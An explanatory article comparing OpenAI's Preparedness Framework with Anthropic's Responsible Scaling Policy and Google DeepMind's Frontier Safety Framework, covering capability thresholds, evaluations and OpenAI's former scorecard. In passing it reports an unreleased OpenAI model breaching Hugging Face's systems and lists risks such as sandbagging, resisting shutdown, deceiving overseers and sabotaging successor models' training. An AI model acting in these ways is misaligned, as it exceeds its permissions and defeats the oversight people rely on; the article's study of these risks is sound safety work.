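# How OpenAI's Preparedness Framework differs from Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks

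## The three frameworks and their current versions

A safety framework sets out which model abilities an AI company considers dangerous, how it tests for them, and what protections it must have in place before it develops or releases a model that has them. OpenAI publishes the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF). These frameworks cover rare and very large harms, and leave everyday faults such as wrong answers or offensive text to other policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the bar at "severe harm", which means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

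### The rule all three began with

All three companies started from the same rule, which is to name an ability that would be dangerous, test models for it, and put stronger safeguards in place if it appears. The rule appeals partly because it requires those safeguards only once a company's own tests find the ability, so people who disagree about how soon dangerous AI will arrive can still agree on the rule.

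A company starts with a threat model, an account of who could do harm, what an AI model would contribute, and what steps would lead to the harm. From this it derives a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. It then uses evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, to assess whether the model has reached the threshold. OpenAI's rule on biological and chemical weapons follows this sequence. The threat model is that terrorists attack with known agents more often than they could without AI. A model reaches the threshold, which OpenAI labels High, if it gives someone with only a basic technical background meaningful help in making such a weapon, compared with what the tools of 2021 allowed. OpenAI must then have working safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use the model, and must protect the model itself to a matching standard of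 security.

A safeguard is any measure that makes the harm less likely. Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, automatically filter questions and answers, or limit who gets access. They also protect the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour, from theft. Safeguards against misuse offer little protection if the weights are stolen, because the thief can train the model to stop refusing and run it without the company's filters.

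Who uses the model also matters. In external deployment, customers or the public can use it, while in internal deployment only the company's own staff and systems can. A model that writes code inside the company, with access to its servers, can do damage before any customer sees it, so OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment (a model acting on aims its makers did not intend) when it uses a model with High cyber ability on a large scale internally. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* describes how an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in 2026.

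The conditional rule's weak point is its reliance on evaluations, which make a model look safer than it is if evaluators fail to draw out what it can do. Anthropic's list of changes to the RSP (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 admission that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which the tester lets a model try many times and keeps the best answer. Anthropic judged the resulting risk to be low. By February 2026, Anthropic was having more trouble telling whether a model had crossed a threshold. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

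### How the documents changed

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both keep public lists of their versions, and OpenAI dates its documents on the front page.

| Company | Framework | Major versions | Latest version as of June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0 (19 September 2023), 2.0 (15 October 2024), 3.0 (24 February 2026) | 3.3 (26 May 2026) |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Beta (18 December 2023), 2 (15 April 2025) | 2 (15 April 2025) |
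| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0 (17 May 2024), 2.0 (4 February 2025), 3.0 (22 September 2025) | 3.1 (17 April 2026) |

Anthropic was the first of the three companies to publish a framework. Version 1.0 of the RSP introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered sets of safeguards that grow stricter as models become more capable, and Anthropic hoped other companies would follow its example. With version 2.0, Anthropic tried to make the policy workable after a year of use. It had reviewed its own compliance and found several small lapses, including a round of evaluations finished three days after a three-month deadline. It concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better compliance tracking, and it lengthened the evaluation interval to six months. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, loosened the tie between thresholds and fixed sets of safeguards. It also committed the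 company to publishing two kinds of document: Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set detailed goals for safety work, and Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all the models Anthropic has deployed.

The version numbers of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy don't reliably show how much a change matters. In March 2025, version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, and split the threshold for AI research in two. Version 2.2, two months later, changed one footnote. Anthropic described the revision as minor, but it meant the ASL-3 security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, and employees with access are among the more obvious people who might steal a model.

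Anthropic has revised the policy often since the rewrite. Version 3.1, of 2 April 2026, clarified that the threshold for AI research refers to a doubling in the pace of AI progress, not in the productivity of researchers, and that Anthropic may pause development even where the policy does not require it. Under version 3.2, of 29 April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body outside Anthropic's management, may now request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly. Version 3.3, of 26 May, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

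OpenAI was planning its framework when Anthropic's first version appeared, or soon after. According to AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, the company described the plan in an October 2023 update for the UK AI Safety Summit, as part of its progress on voluntary commitments made that July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) came out in December and was meant to set up processes to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against catastrophic risks" from increasingly powerful models. No model was then close to the levels of ability it described. OpenAI later said it had wanted a guide for recognising progress in capability and planning its response.

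OpenAI wrote Version 2 to prepare for models that would be dangerous without safeguards. Until then, OpenAI wrote, it had been confident that its models were safe to release in the areas it tracked because their abilities were limited. It now expected systems that would "soon" be able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm, and it needed protections it could rely on. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the main changes. OpenAI reduced its levels to two thresholds, High and Critical, and attached specific obligations to each. It added a separate report on safeguards and a set of "research categories" for dangers that did not yet meet its criteria for full tracking. It removed persuasion from the framework and now deals with it through limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse, among other means. Because advances in reasoning let OpenAI improve its models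 more often, sometimes without a major new training run, it also wanted automated evaluations that could keep up.

Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's framework introduced Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), thresholds at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 2.0 recommended a security level for each CCL, set out a more consistent procedure for choosing deployment safeguards, and addressed the risk that a model might deliberately deceive its overseers. Version 3.0 added a CCL for harmful manipulation and gave more attention to models that might interfere with people's ability to direct them or shut them down. Version 3.1 added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), for risks that are significant but not severe.

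### What is in force

Anthropic and Google DeepMind each work under the newest version on their public lists, but OpenAI has said that its current framework is no longer enough. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI posted on 18 August, cited the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that Astra, a model the company was about to release, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI wanted an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Most of the obligations in version 2 take effect when a model is about to be released, and only Critical ability triggers the full set during development. OpenAI now wants to combine monitoring, alignment work and security during training as well as deployment.

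Both Axios and The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported OpenAI's planned changes to its Preparedness Framework as a rewrite. OpenAI's post used milder wording, saying that the company "will evolve" the framework and intends to involve outside organisations, and gave no date. The two outlets also described the framework as dating mostly from 2023, which understates the April 2025 revision that changed the categories, levels and reports.

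There was no sign by mid-November 2026 that OpenAI had replaced version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. The posts on its *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November include an updated Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, and several reports on misuse and misalignment, but no new framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model release on 17 November, still follows version 2's three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The passages that Mowshowitz quotes from it in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) still grade the models as High or Critical.

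Version 2 is therefore most likely the version in force, but it no longer contains all of OpenAI's rules. In August OpenAI made a new monitoring system compulsory whenever it trains by reinforcement learning (learning from rewarded attempts) or evaluates its stronger models with tools. OpenAI announced this requirement in a blog post and did not add it to the framework.

### From promise to legal duty

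At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI developers, including these three, voluntarily promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks in time for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Google DeepMind issued version 2.0 of its framework a week before Paris, and OpenAI (2025) said in its progress report for the summit that a revised framework would follow later that year. A company that makes such a promise can also rewrite it, and Anthropic and OpenAI both call their frameworks living documents.

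Legislators have since made part of this practice mandatory. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. All three companies have signed the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The code calls for a written framework and, where necessary, a published summary.

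The laws do not require a company to include everything it has promised in the document it files. OpenAI wrote a separate compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to cover the Californian and European rules. When OpenAI (2026) published it in May, the company said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go further than the law requires. Those practices still depend largely on OpenAI keeping its promises.

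Because these documents change so often, a useful comparison has to look at particular provisions. These cover where each company sets its thresholds, how it grades a model against them, what it records, and who can read those records. They also cover which safeguards the company requires, who decides whether they are enough, and whether it may relax them because a rival has released something riskier. The hardest case is a model that reaches the framework's highest threshold, where the rule may be to stop. Together, these provisions determine how stringent a framework is, meaning how much it demands, how little it leaves to discretion, and how hard it is to set aside. Outside graders have tried to score this stringency. Comparing the provisions also shows which ideas the companies took from one another and which stayed with OpenAI.

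## Capability thresholds: High and Critical, AI Safety Levels, Critical Capability Levels

OpenAI's High, Anthropic's ASL-3 and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) describe different things. High is a grade that OpenAI gives to a model's ability in one field. ASL-3 is a set of safeguards that Anthropic puts around a model. A CCL is the minimum capability a model would need before it could lead to severe harm. Anthropic's counterpart to High is a capability threshold, and ASL-3 is part of what Anthropic does when a model reaches that threshold.

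### What each label describes

OpenAI grades a model separately in each Tracked Category. High means the model significantly increases a risk that already exists. Critical means the model creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of attack "with no ready precedent". In biology, that could be a new pathogen that spreads easily and kills millions. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's grades for its November 2026 models. GPT-6.2 Astra was Critical in cybersecurity and High in the other two categories. GPT-6.2 Sol, released with it, had the same grades except in AI self-improvement, where it fell short of High.

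Anthropic at first used ASLs to label both models and safeguards. In October 2024 it restricted the term to safeguards and introduced separate capability thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, describes ASL Standards as "a set of technical and operational measures". Strictly speaking, then, "ASL-3" describes the protections under which Anthropic runs a model, not the model itself. Not every threshold has its own ASL. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the evaluations for the next ASL in advance, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

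Version 3 kept only part of this system. The current text is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in force since 8 July. Anthropic still uses ASLs to refer to the protections it maintains for existing models, but no longer uses them to set requirements for future models, because it found a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" for abilities that nobody has yet seen (Appendix B). For each threshold, the policy now describes the argument a developer should be able to make and which attackers that argument has to cover. These are recommendations to the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following them unilaterally. ASL-3 is still the name of a set of protections in use, but the policy lists no controls for an ASL-4.

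Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), earlier versions of which carried Google DeepMind's name, staff identify the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then define a Critical Capability Level (CCL) as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to do so. A CCL describes a model without mitigations, so a model that reaches one can still be acceptably safe to release once Google has added safeguards. The same is true of OpenAI's High threshold.

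In April 2026, Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), a tier below its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). It has so far set two, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and one for a model's stealth and situational awareness. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), welcomes the new tier because it starts risk assessment and mitigation earlier. The post also distinguishes TCLs from Google DeepMind's existing alert thresholds, which warn that a model may reach a CCL before the next full assessment. A model that reaches a TCL needs a risk assessment even if it never comes near a CCL.

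OpenAI had done the opposite a year earlier by dropping the low and medium levels of its first framework. Anthropic has no lower tier either, though it notes that earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research might be sensible.

### How large a harm has to be

All of these labels depend on some idea of severe harm, but only OpenAI quantifies it, as thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI deliberately set the bar high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. Either criterion is enough, so a cyberattack that killed nobody but caused $300 billion in damage would count.

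The number specifies how bad an outcome has to be, but not how likely. Two evaluators could agree that an attack would kill thousands and still disagree about whether a model makes it likely enough to matter. That judgement depends on how they interpret words such as "meaningful" and "significantly", which all three companies use in some form.

Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. It intends the term's plain meaning and leaves legal definitions, including California's, to separate compliance documents. It comes closest to specifying how severe a harm must be in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which covers events with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19.

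Google doesn't define "severe", even though its new tier depends on the difference between severe and significant harm. The GovAI researcher's post raises this objection about the CBRN levels in particular, because the TCL and the CCL cover almost the same capability and differ only in the size of the harm.

Taken literally, Anthropic's examples describe a much larger event than OpenAI's minimum. An attack that killed five thousand people would be severe harm under OpenAI's definition, but few people would say it had destabilised global systems. Anthropic might still count it, because its threshold for known weapons requires only "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Google DeepMind's evaluators would have to decide for themselves whether five thousand deaths were severe or merely significant.

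### How a danger qualifies for tracking

OpenAI also publishes the test that a field of capability must pass to become a Tracked Category. The risk has to meet five criteria:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the AI capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a plausible threat model in the field leads to harm on the scale of OpenAI's definition.
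- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those attackers using existing tools without frontier AI. OpenAI offers the tools of 2021 as an example of the baseline.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible measure would remedy it.

OpenAI puts some dangers that fail this test into its Research Categories. These have no High or Critical thresholds. OpenAI undertakes to develop threat models and better measurements for them, and to share summaries of its findings where feasible. There are five:

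- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long harmful plan without human direction
- sandbagging, or performing differently in tests than in real use
- autonomous replication and adaptation, which includes surviving, copying itself and resisting shutdown
- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving overseers
- nuclear and radiological risk

OpenAI's first framework had a category called Model Autonomy. In version 2, OpenAI split it into self-improvement, long-range autonomy, and autonomous replication and adaptation, and made only self-improvement a Tracked Category. It reasoned that self-improvement poses a distinct risk of rapid acceleration in AI capability that people would struggle to follow and might be unable to reverse. It thought the threat models for the other two were not mature enough.

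A drawback of the measurability criterion is that a severe and quite plausible danger can get no threshold because nobody knows how to test for it. Deception by a model is a likely example. In OpenAI's defence, a threshold that nobody can test for may be of little use. For example, a model reaches Google DeepMind's stealth and situational awareness TCL when Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The GovAI researcher's post calls this definition notably vague and says it is unclear which evaluations would show whether a model meets it, but also says this is arguably the most important TCL to get right. Google DeepMind has at least committed to periodic risk assessments of any model that reaches the TCL, whereas OpenAI has no equivalent threshold.

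Neither Google DeepMind's framework nor Anthropic's has a comparable list of criteria. Google DeepMind says early research suggested that its four risk domains were the most likely sources of significant or severe harm. Anthropic commits to explaining in each Risk Report how it decided which threats to assess.

### Dangers that only some of the companies cover

The choice of fields produces larger differences between the companies than the wording of any single threshold.

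| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and chemical weapons | High and Critical | Two thresholds, for known and novel weapons | One CCL and one TCL |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research Category | No threshold of their own | Part of the CBRN CCL and TCL |
| Cyberattack | High and Critical | No threshold | One CCL |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Outside the framework since 2025 | No threshold | One exploratory CCL |
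| Misalignment | Several Research Categories | One threshold | One TCL |
| Automation of AI research | High and Critical | One threshold, with two ways to meet it | Two CCLs |

The gap in Anthropic's column for cyberattack is the most surprising. Cybersecurity is the only field in which OpenAI has placed a released model at Critical, but the RSP has no threshold for it, so no level of hacking ability alone would cross one. Anthropic may still have safeguards against hacking, since it writes that the RSP covers the catastrophic risks it prioritises most and that its Usage Policy and other work address further concerns.

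Google DeepMind fully covers nuclear and radiological weapons, in the same CCL as biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI covers them partly, saying that it may heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government, in part because the work involves classified information. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's framework had a CBRN threshold that included nuclear weapons, but the weapons thresholds in version 3.4 name only chemical and biological ones. Version 3.4 does give weapons development as an example of a field in which automated research could be dangerous, although Anthropic's evaluations for the automated research threshold currently focus on AI research.

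Of the three companies, only Google DeepMind has a threshold for persuasion. Its CCL describes a model that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, with additional expected harm on a severe scale. Google calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially. It also says that harm from manipulation would develop more slowly than other harms and that society has some defences against it. This may be why persuasion does not fit well with OpenAI's fifth criterion, which requires harm to be immediate or beyond remedy. The criterion leaves open whether a manipulated election is beyond remedy.

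The companies' approaches to misalignment differ most in what triggers concern. Anthropic's threshold depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity to pursue goals autonomously and by subterfuge. Such a system crosses the threshold if it could plausibly carry out sabotage that made a later global catastrophe much more likely. In the near term, Anthropic is mostly thinking of models used inside AI companies, where they could tamper with the training of their successors. A company could therefore cross this threshold just by giving an existing model more access. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats misalignment as its first threat model.

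OpenAI's framework usually addresses misalignment in combination with other capabilities. For example, if a model is High or Critical in a Tracked Category and also shows long-range autonomy, OpenAI plans to produce a separate report on safeguards against misalignment. A model that was very good at deceiving its overseers but below High in every Tracked Category would not reach any OpenAI threshold, though it could reach Google DeepMind's TCL on that ability alone. Under Anthropic's policy, the outcome would depend largely on what the model had access to.

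### The thresholds side by side

The next table summarizes each threshold in the three fields where comparison is most useful. Anthropic's thresholds have no short grades like High, so the table describes them directly.

| Field | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known biological weapons | High: gives novices with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to create or obtain, and to deploy, potentially catastrophic weapons | CBRN uplift level 1: helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
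| Novel or automated biological weapons | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or makes a regulated or novel one without human intervention | Lets a well-resourced team develop and deploy a novel weapon without a world-leading specialist | No separate level |
| Cyberattack at scale | High: removes bottlenecks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | None | Cyber uplift level 1: helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
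| Novel cyberattack | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or plans and executes novel attacks from a high-level goal | None | No separate level |
| Help with AI research | High: has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | None | None |
| Faster AI progress | Critical: causes a generational improvement in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, with further acceleration likely | ML R&D acceleration level 1: use of the model has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates |
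| Full automation of AI research | Critical: acts as a superhuman research scientist | Could replace all research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost | ML R&D automation level 1: can do the work of any Google AI research team at roughly the same cost |

#### Biological weapons

The three companies' thresholds for known biological weapons look similar, and many models that reached one would reach them all, but their wording differs on what the attacker has to achieve. OpenAI's High threshold requires only that the model help a novice create the agent. Anthropic's also includes deploying it. Google DeepMind's depends on how much expected harm the model adds, and therefore on the attacker completing every step. A model that enabled a novice to produce the agent but gave no help with releasing it would reach OpenAI's threshold, while its status at the other two companies would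 be debatable. A model would therefore probably reach OpenAI's threshold first, although it might reach Google DeepMind's lower CBRN tier at about the same point.

The baselines also differ. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI, which is nearly equivalent. Without a fixed baseline, a company might compare each new model only with the last one and never find that any single model added much. Anthropic gives no baseline date for known weapons. For novel weapons, it uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023, which is a slightly harder baseline to exceed.

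For more advanced weapons, a model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a novel threat comparable to agents that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention puts in its most dangerous class. It also reaches Critical if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can fully produce a regulated or novel agent without human intervention. A model that could run a fully automated laboratory to produce a known pathogen would therefore be Critical under OpenAI's framework but would remain at the known-weapons threshold under Anthropic's.

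Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons describes the model's users in more detail. They are a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, who would normally need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace that specialist from design through deployment. A model could reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for novel weapons earlier, because its user may already be an expert and only has to develop the threat, not deploy it.

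OpenAI uses separate sets of evaluations for the High and Critical thresholds in biology. The category also includes chemical weapons, but OpenAI concentrates on biological tests because biological threats are potentially more severe. It uses the results as indicators for the whole category.

#### Cyberattack

OpenAI treated its GPT-5.6 models as High for cyber ability, writing that they were a meaningful step up but did not reach the highest level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September 2026, announced that Astra was the first model the company had placed at Critical. OpenAI explained that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with nobody guiding each step. OpenAI then described the released version, GPT-6 Astra, as the most capable model it had broadly deployed.

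Google DeepMind has only one cyber CCL, so its framework doesn't formally distinguish a model that makes familiar attacks cheaper from one that invents new attacks. The CCL probably falls between OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds. A model that automates the discovery of useful vulnerabilities could reach High, but it would reach the CCL only if the resulting attacks were likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale. A model at Critical would almost certainly meet that condition.

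#### Automation of AI research

All three companies worry that AI could speed up its own development until human oversight can't keep pace, but they disagree about how much of a speedup that would take.

OpenAI's High threshold requires a model to give every researcher the equivalent of a good engineering assistant, but it doesn't require a measured change in the overall pace of progress. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model at this level that OpenAI has released to outsiders. Critical is a much higher threshold. It requires a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, with the faster pace lasting several months. OpenAI suggests that one fifth of the 2024 time might be four weeks, which implies an original interval of about twenty weeks. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, because it shows up after research has already accelerated, and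 pairs it with a leading indicator, a superhuman research-scientist agent.

Anthropic's threshold is a doubled rate of progress, meaning two years' normal progress in one year. In its example, a developer normally triples its computing power and makes its algorithms three times as efficient each year, which together give a ninefold improvement in what Anthropic calls effective scale. Two such years give 9 × 9, or 81, so a doubled rate means an 81-fold improvement in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this, because twice the input doesn't always produce twice the progress. By the same arithmetic, OpenAI's fivefold speed would mean five nines multiplied together, or a roughly 59,000-fold improvement in a year. OpenAI does not measure generations this way, so the comparison is only a rough illustration of the distance between the two tests.

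Anthropic adds several conditions. Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three model generations. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Version 3.4 made explicit that the threshold would not be met if overall progress were steady or slowing and AI tools were only preventing a worse slowdown, however much the tools were contributing. OpenAI's High has no such exception because it depends on the model's effect on researchers' work.

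Google DeepMind doesn't quantify "substantially accelerating", so a model could reach its acceleration level before or after Anthropic's doubling. Google DeepMind requires that people have already used the model to speed up AI development, whereas Anthropic also counts acceleration that it expects. Google DeepMind's full-automation level is slightly harder to reach than Anthropic's, because the model must work at approximately the cost of the human team, while Anthropic allows up to five times that. OpenAI's requirement of a superhuman research scientist appears harder still to meet.

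The difference between observing and expecting became important in November 2026. Anthropic's August Risk Report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the private version of the report and agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures, but that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

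Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, went further and argued from METR's findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report. AP (2026) summarised the findings as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, but the previous year is not the baseline in Anthropic's policy.

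On 10 November Anthropic stated in a filing to investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, from the day before, Anthropic did not consider that particular model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other a forecast. Forecasting lets a company act before the evidence is complete, which matters when research moves faster than the benchmarks that measure it, but it also makes the decision harder for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

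On these figures, Anthropic has reached its only threshold for automated research at a research speed well below OpenAI's Critical threshold. An OpenAI model with a similar effect would be at High, the level GPT-6.2 Astra has already reached.

### Classifying one model three ways

A hypothetical model helps novices make a known pathogen. In controlled trials, people with an undergraduate science degree and no specialist training succeed far more often with the model's help than similar people without it. The model can't design anything new, and a person still has to do the laboratory work.

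OpenAI would grade the model High in biological and chemical capability. If the comparison group used today's chatbots, the trial would understate what the model adds, because OpenAI's baseline is the tools of 2021. OpenAI has treated the GPT-5.6 models as High in this category and placed both GPT-6.2 models there too. Whether a model has reached Critical may be harder to judge. Mowshowitz doubted that the GPT-6.2 models deserved Critical in biology, but was not confident that they didn't.

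Under Anthropic's policy, the model would cross the threshold for known weapons if it also helped with deploying the pathogen and the pathogen had serious catastrophic potential. Anthropic would then apply its ASL-3 protections. An evaluator who reported that "the model is ASL-3" would be confusing those protections with the finding that the model crossed the threshold.

Evaluators would have to estimate what people with low to medium resources could do with the model in Google DeepMind's reference scenarios. If the added harm was likely to be severe, the model would reach CBRN uplift level 1. If the evaluators expected a material risk of attacks with significant but less than severe harm, it would reach only the TCL. Because there is no numerical boundary, two careful evaluators could disagree about the same trial.

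If the model could operate an automated laboratory and make the same pathogen with no human help, OpenAI would move it to Critical. It would stay at Anthropic's threshold for known weapons and, if the expected harm was severe, at the same Google DeepMind CCL. If the model instead enabled a well-funded team with no leading specialist to design and release a new pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, it would be Critical at OpenAI and would cross Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. Google DeepMind has no higher CBRN level, and before applying its existing one, its evaluators would have to decide whether a team with millions of dollars counts as medium-resourced.

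## OpenAI's scorecard

In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI planned to grade its frontier models low, medium, high or critical in each of four risk categories, and to record the grades in a table it called the scorecard. "We really need to have science," Aleksander Madry, OpenAI's head of preparedness, said in Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023). In April 2025, OpenAI dropped the scorecard and the two lower grades, leaving High and Critical.

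### How the grades worked

The scorecard's categories were cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. Persuasion included deception and social engineering, and model autonomy included self-replication and AI research. OpenAI defined each grade by what a model could do and called these definitions speculative.

| Category | Low | Medium | High | Critical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
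| Cybersecurity | Helps attackers only with tasks such as translation | Makes attackers much faster, for example by more than doubling their speed on key tasks | Develops valuable exploits against hardened targets unaided, or carries out a whole attack from a detailed plan | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in all software unaided, or devises and executes novel attacks from a high-level goal |
| CBRN | Is about as useful as textbooks and search engines | Helps experts make a known threat | Helps anyone with basic training make a threat, or lets an expert develop a novel one | Helps anyone at all make a known threat, lets an expert develop a highly dangerous novel one, or automates the whole process |
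| Persuasion | Matches a low-quality article | Matches typical human writing, such as an op-ed | Matches a "country-wide change agent" | Convinces almost anyone to act against their own interest |
| Model autonomy | Takes single actions on instruction | Chains actions together and acquires resources, or completes well-specified coding tasks | Does open-ended machine-learning work that is a significant step towards self-improvement | Survives and copies itself in the wild, escapes OpenAI's security, or does AI research with no human help |

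OpenAI's template had a fifth row, "unknown unknowns", for catastrophic risks that the four categories missed.

Each row had two grades, one before mitigation and one after, and they had different consequences. OpenAI would set the first by testing versions of the model without safeguards, including versions trained further for the misuse in question, to find the worst case it knew how to produce. It would set the second by running the same tests on the version with safeguards. It planned to repeat the tests as often as necessary, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model had more than doubled.

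| Grade | If the model had it before mitigation | If the model still had it after mitigation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low or medium | No extra requirement | OpenAI could deploy the model |
| High | OpenAI had to harden its security against theft of the model | OpenAI could develop the model further but not deploy it |
| Critical | OpenAI also needed dependable evidence that the model would not start critical-risk tasks unless told to | OpenAI could not develop the model further, except to make it safer |

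These rules also applied when OpenAI forecast that a model would reach high or critical, since better security takes time to build. In one of OpenAI's examples, a newly trained model is graded high in persuasion. OpenAI would have to protect it from thieves such as foreign disinformation groups, and could not release it until safeguards lowered the grade to medium.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a model's overall grade was its highest grade in any category, so a model graded low in three categories and critical in one would be graded critical overall.

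### Three published scorecards

GPT-4o was graded low risk in three categories and medium in persuasion, which made it medium overall. The grades rose over the next two cards in the table. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* covers a small reasoning model, and the *Deep Research System Card* (2025) covers a tool that researches questions on the web.

| Category | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Deep research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
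| Cybersecurity | Low | Low | Medium |
| CBRN | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Persuasion | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Model autonomy | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Overall | Medium | Medium | Medium |

The tests behind GPT-4o's grades show that a graded model could be far from dangerous. OpenAI gave it 172 hacking challenges with ten attempts at each, and it solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. It failed all 100 trials of the complete self-replication tasks, often because it got stuck on simple mistakes. In persuasion, its articles and chatbots were no more convincing overall than articles by professional writers, but they did better in three of twelve comparisons, which put GPT-4o just over the threshold OpenAI had set in advance for a grade above low. Its voice was still graded low, with AI audio clips shifting opinions 78% as much as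 human ones did.

The overall grade hid most of the detail in the category grades. GPT-4o was rated medium because of one borderline result about political opinions, while deep research was rated medium because it was medium in every category. Between August 2024 and February 2025, three categories rose from low to medium in the published system cards, while OpenAI still considered all of these models safe to release.

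Anthropic's ASLs and Google DeepMind's CCLs did not provide a record like OpenAI's scorecard. When Anthropic used ASLs to label models, it gave each model a single level covering every danger. A model far below a CCL has the same formal status as one just short of it, although Google DeepMind's alert thresholds give some warning when a model gets close.

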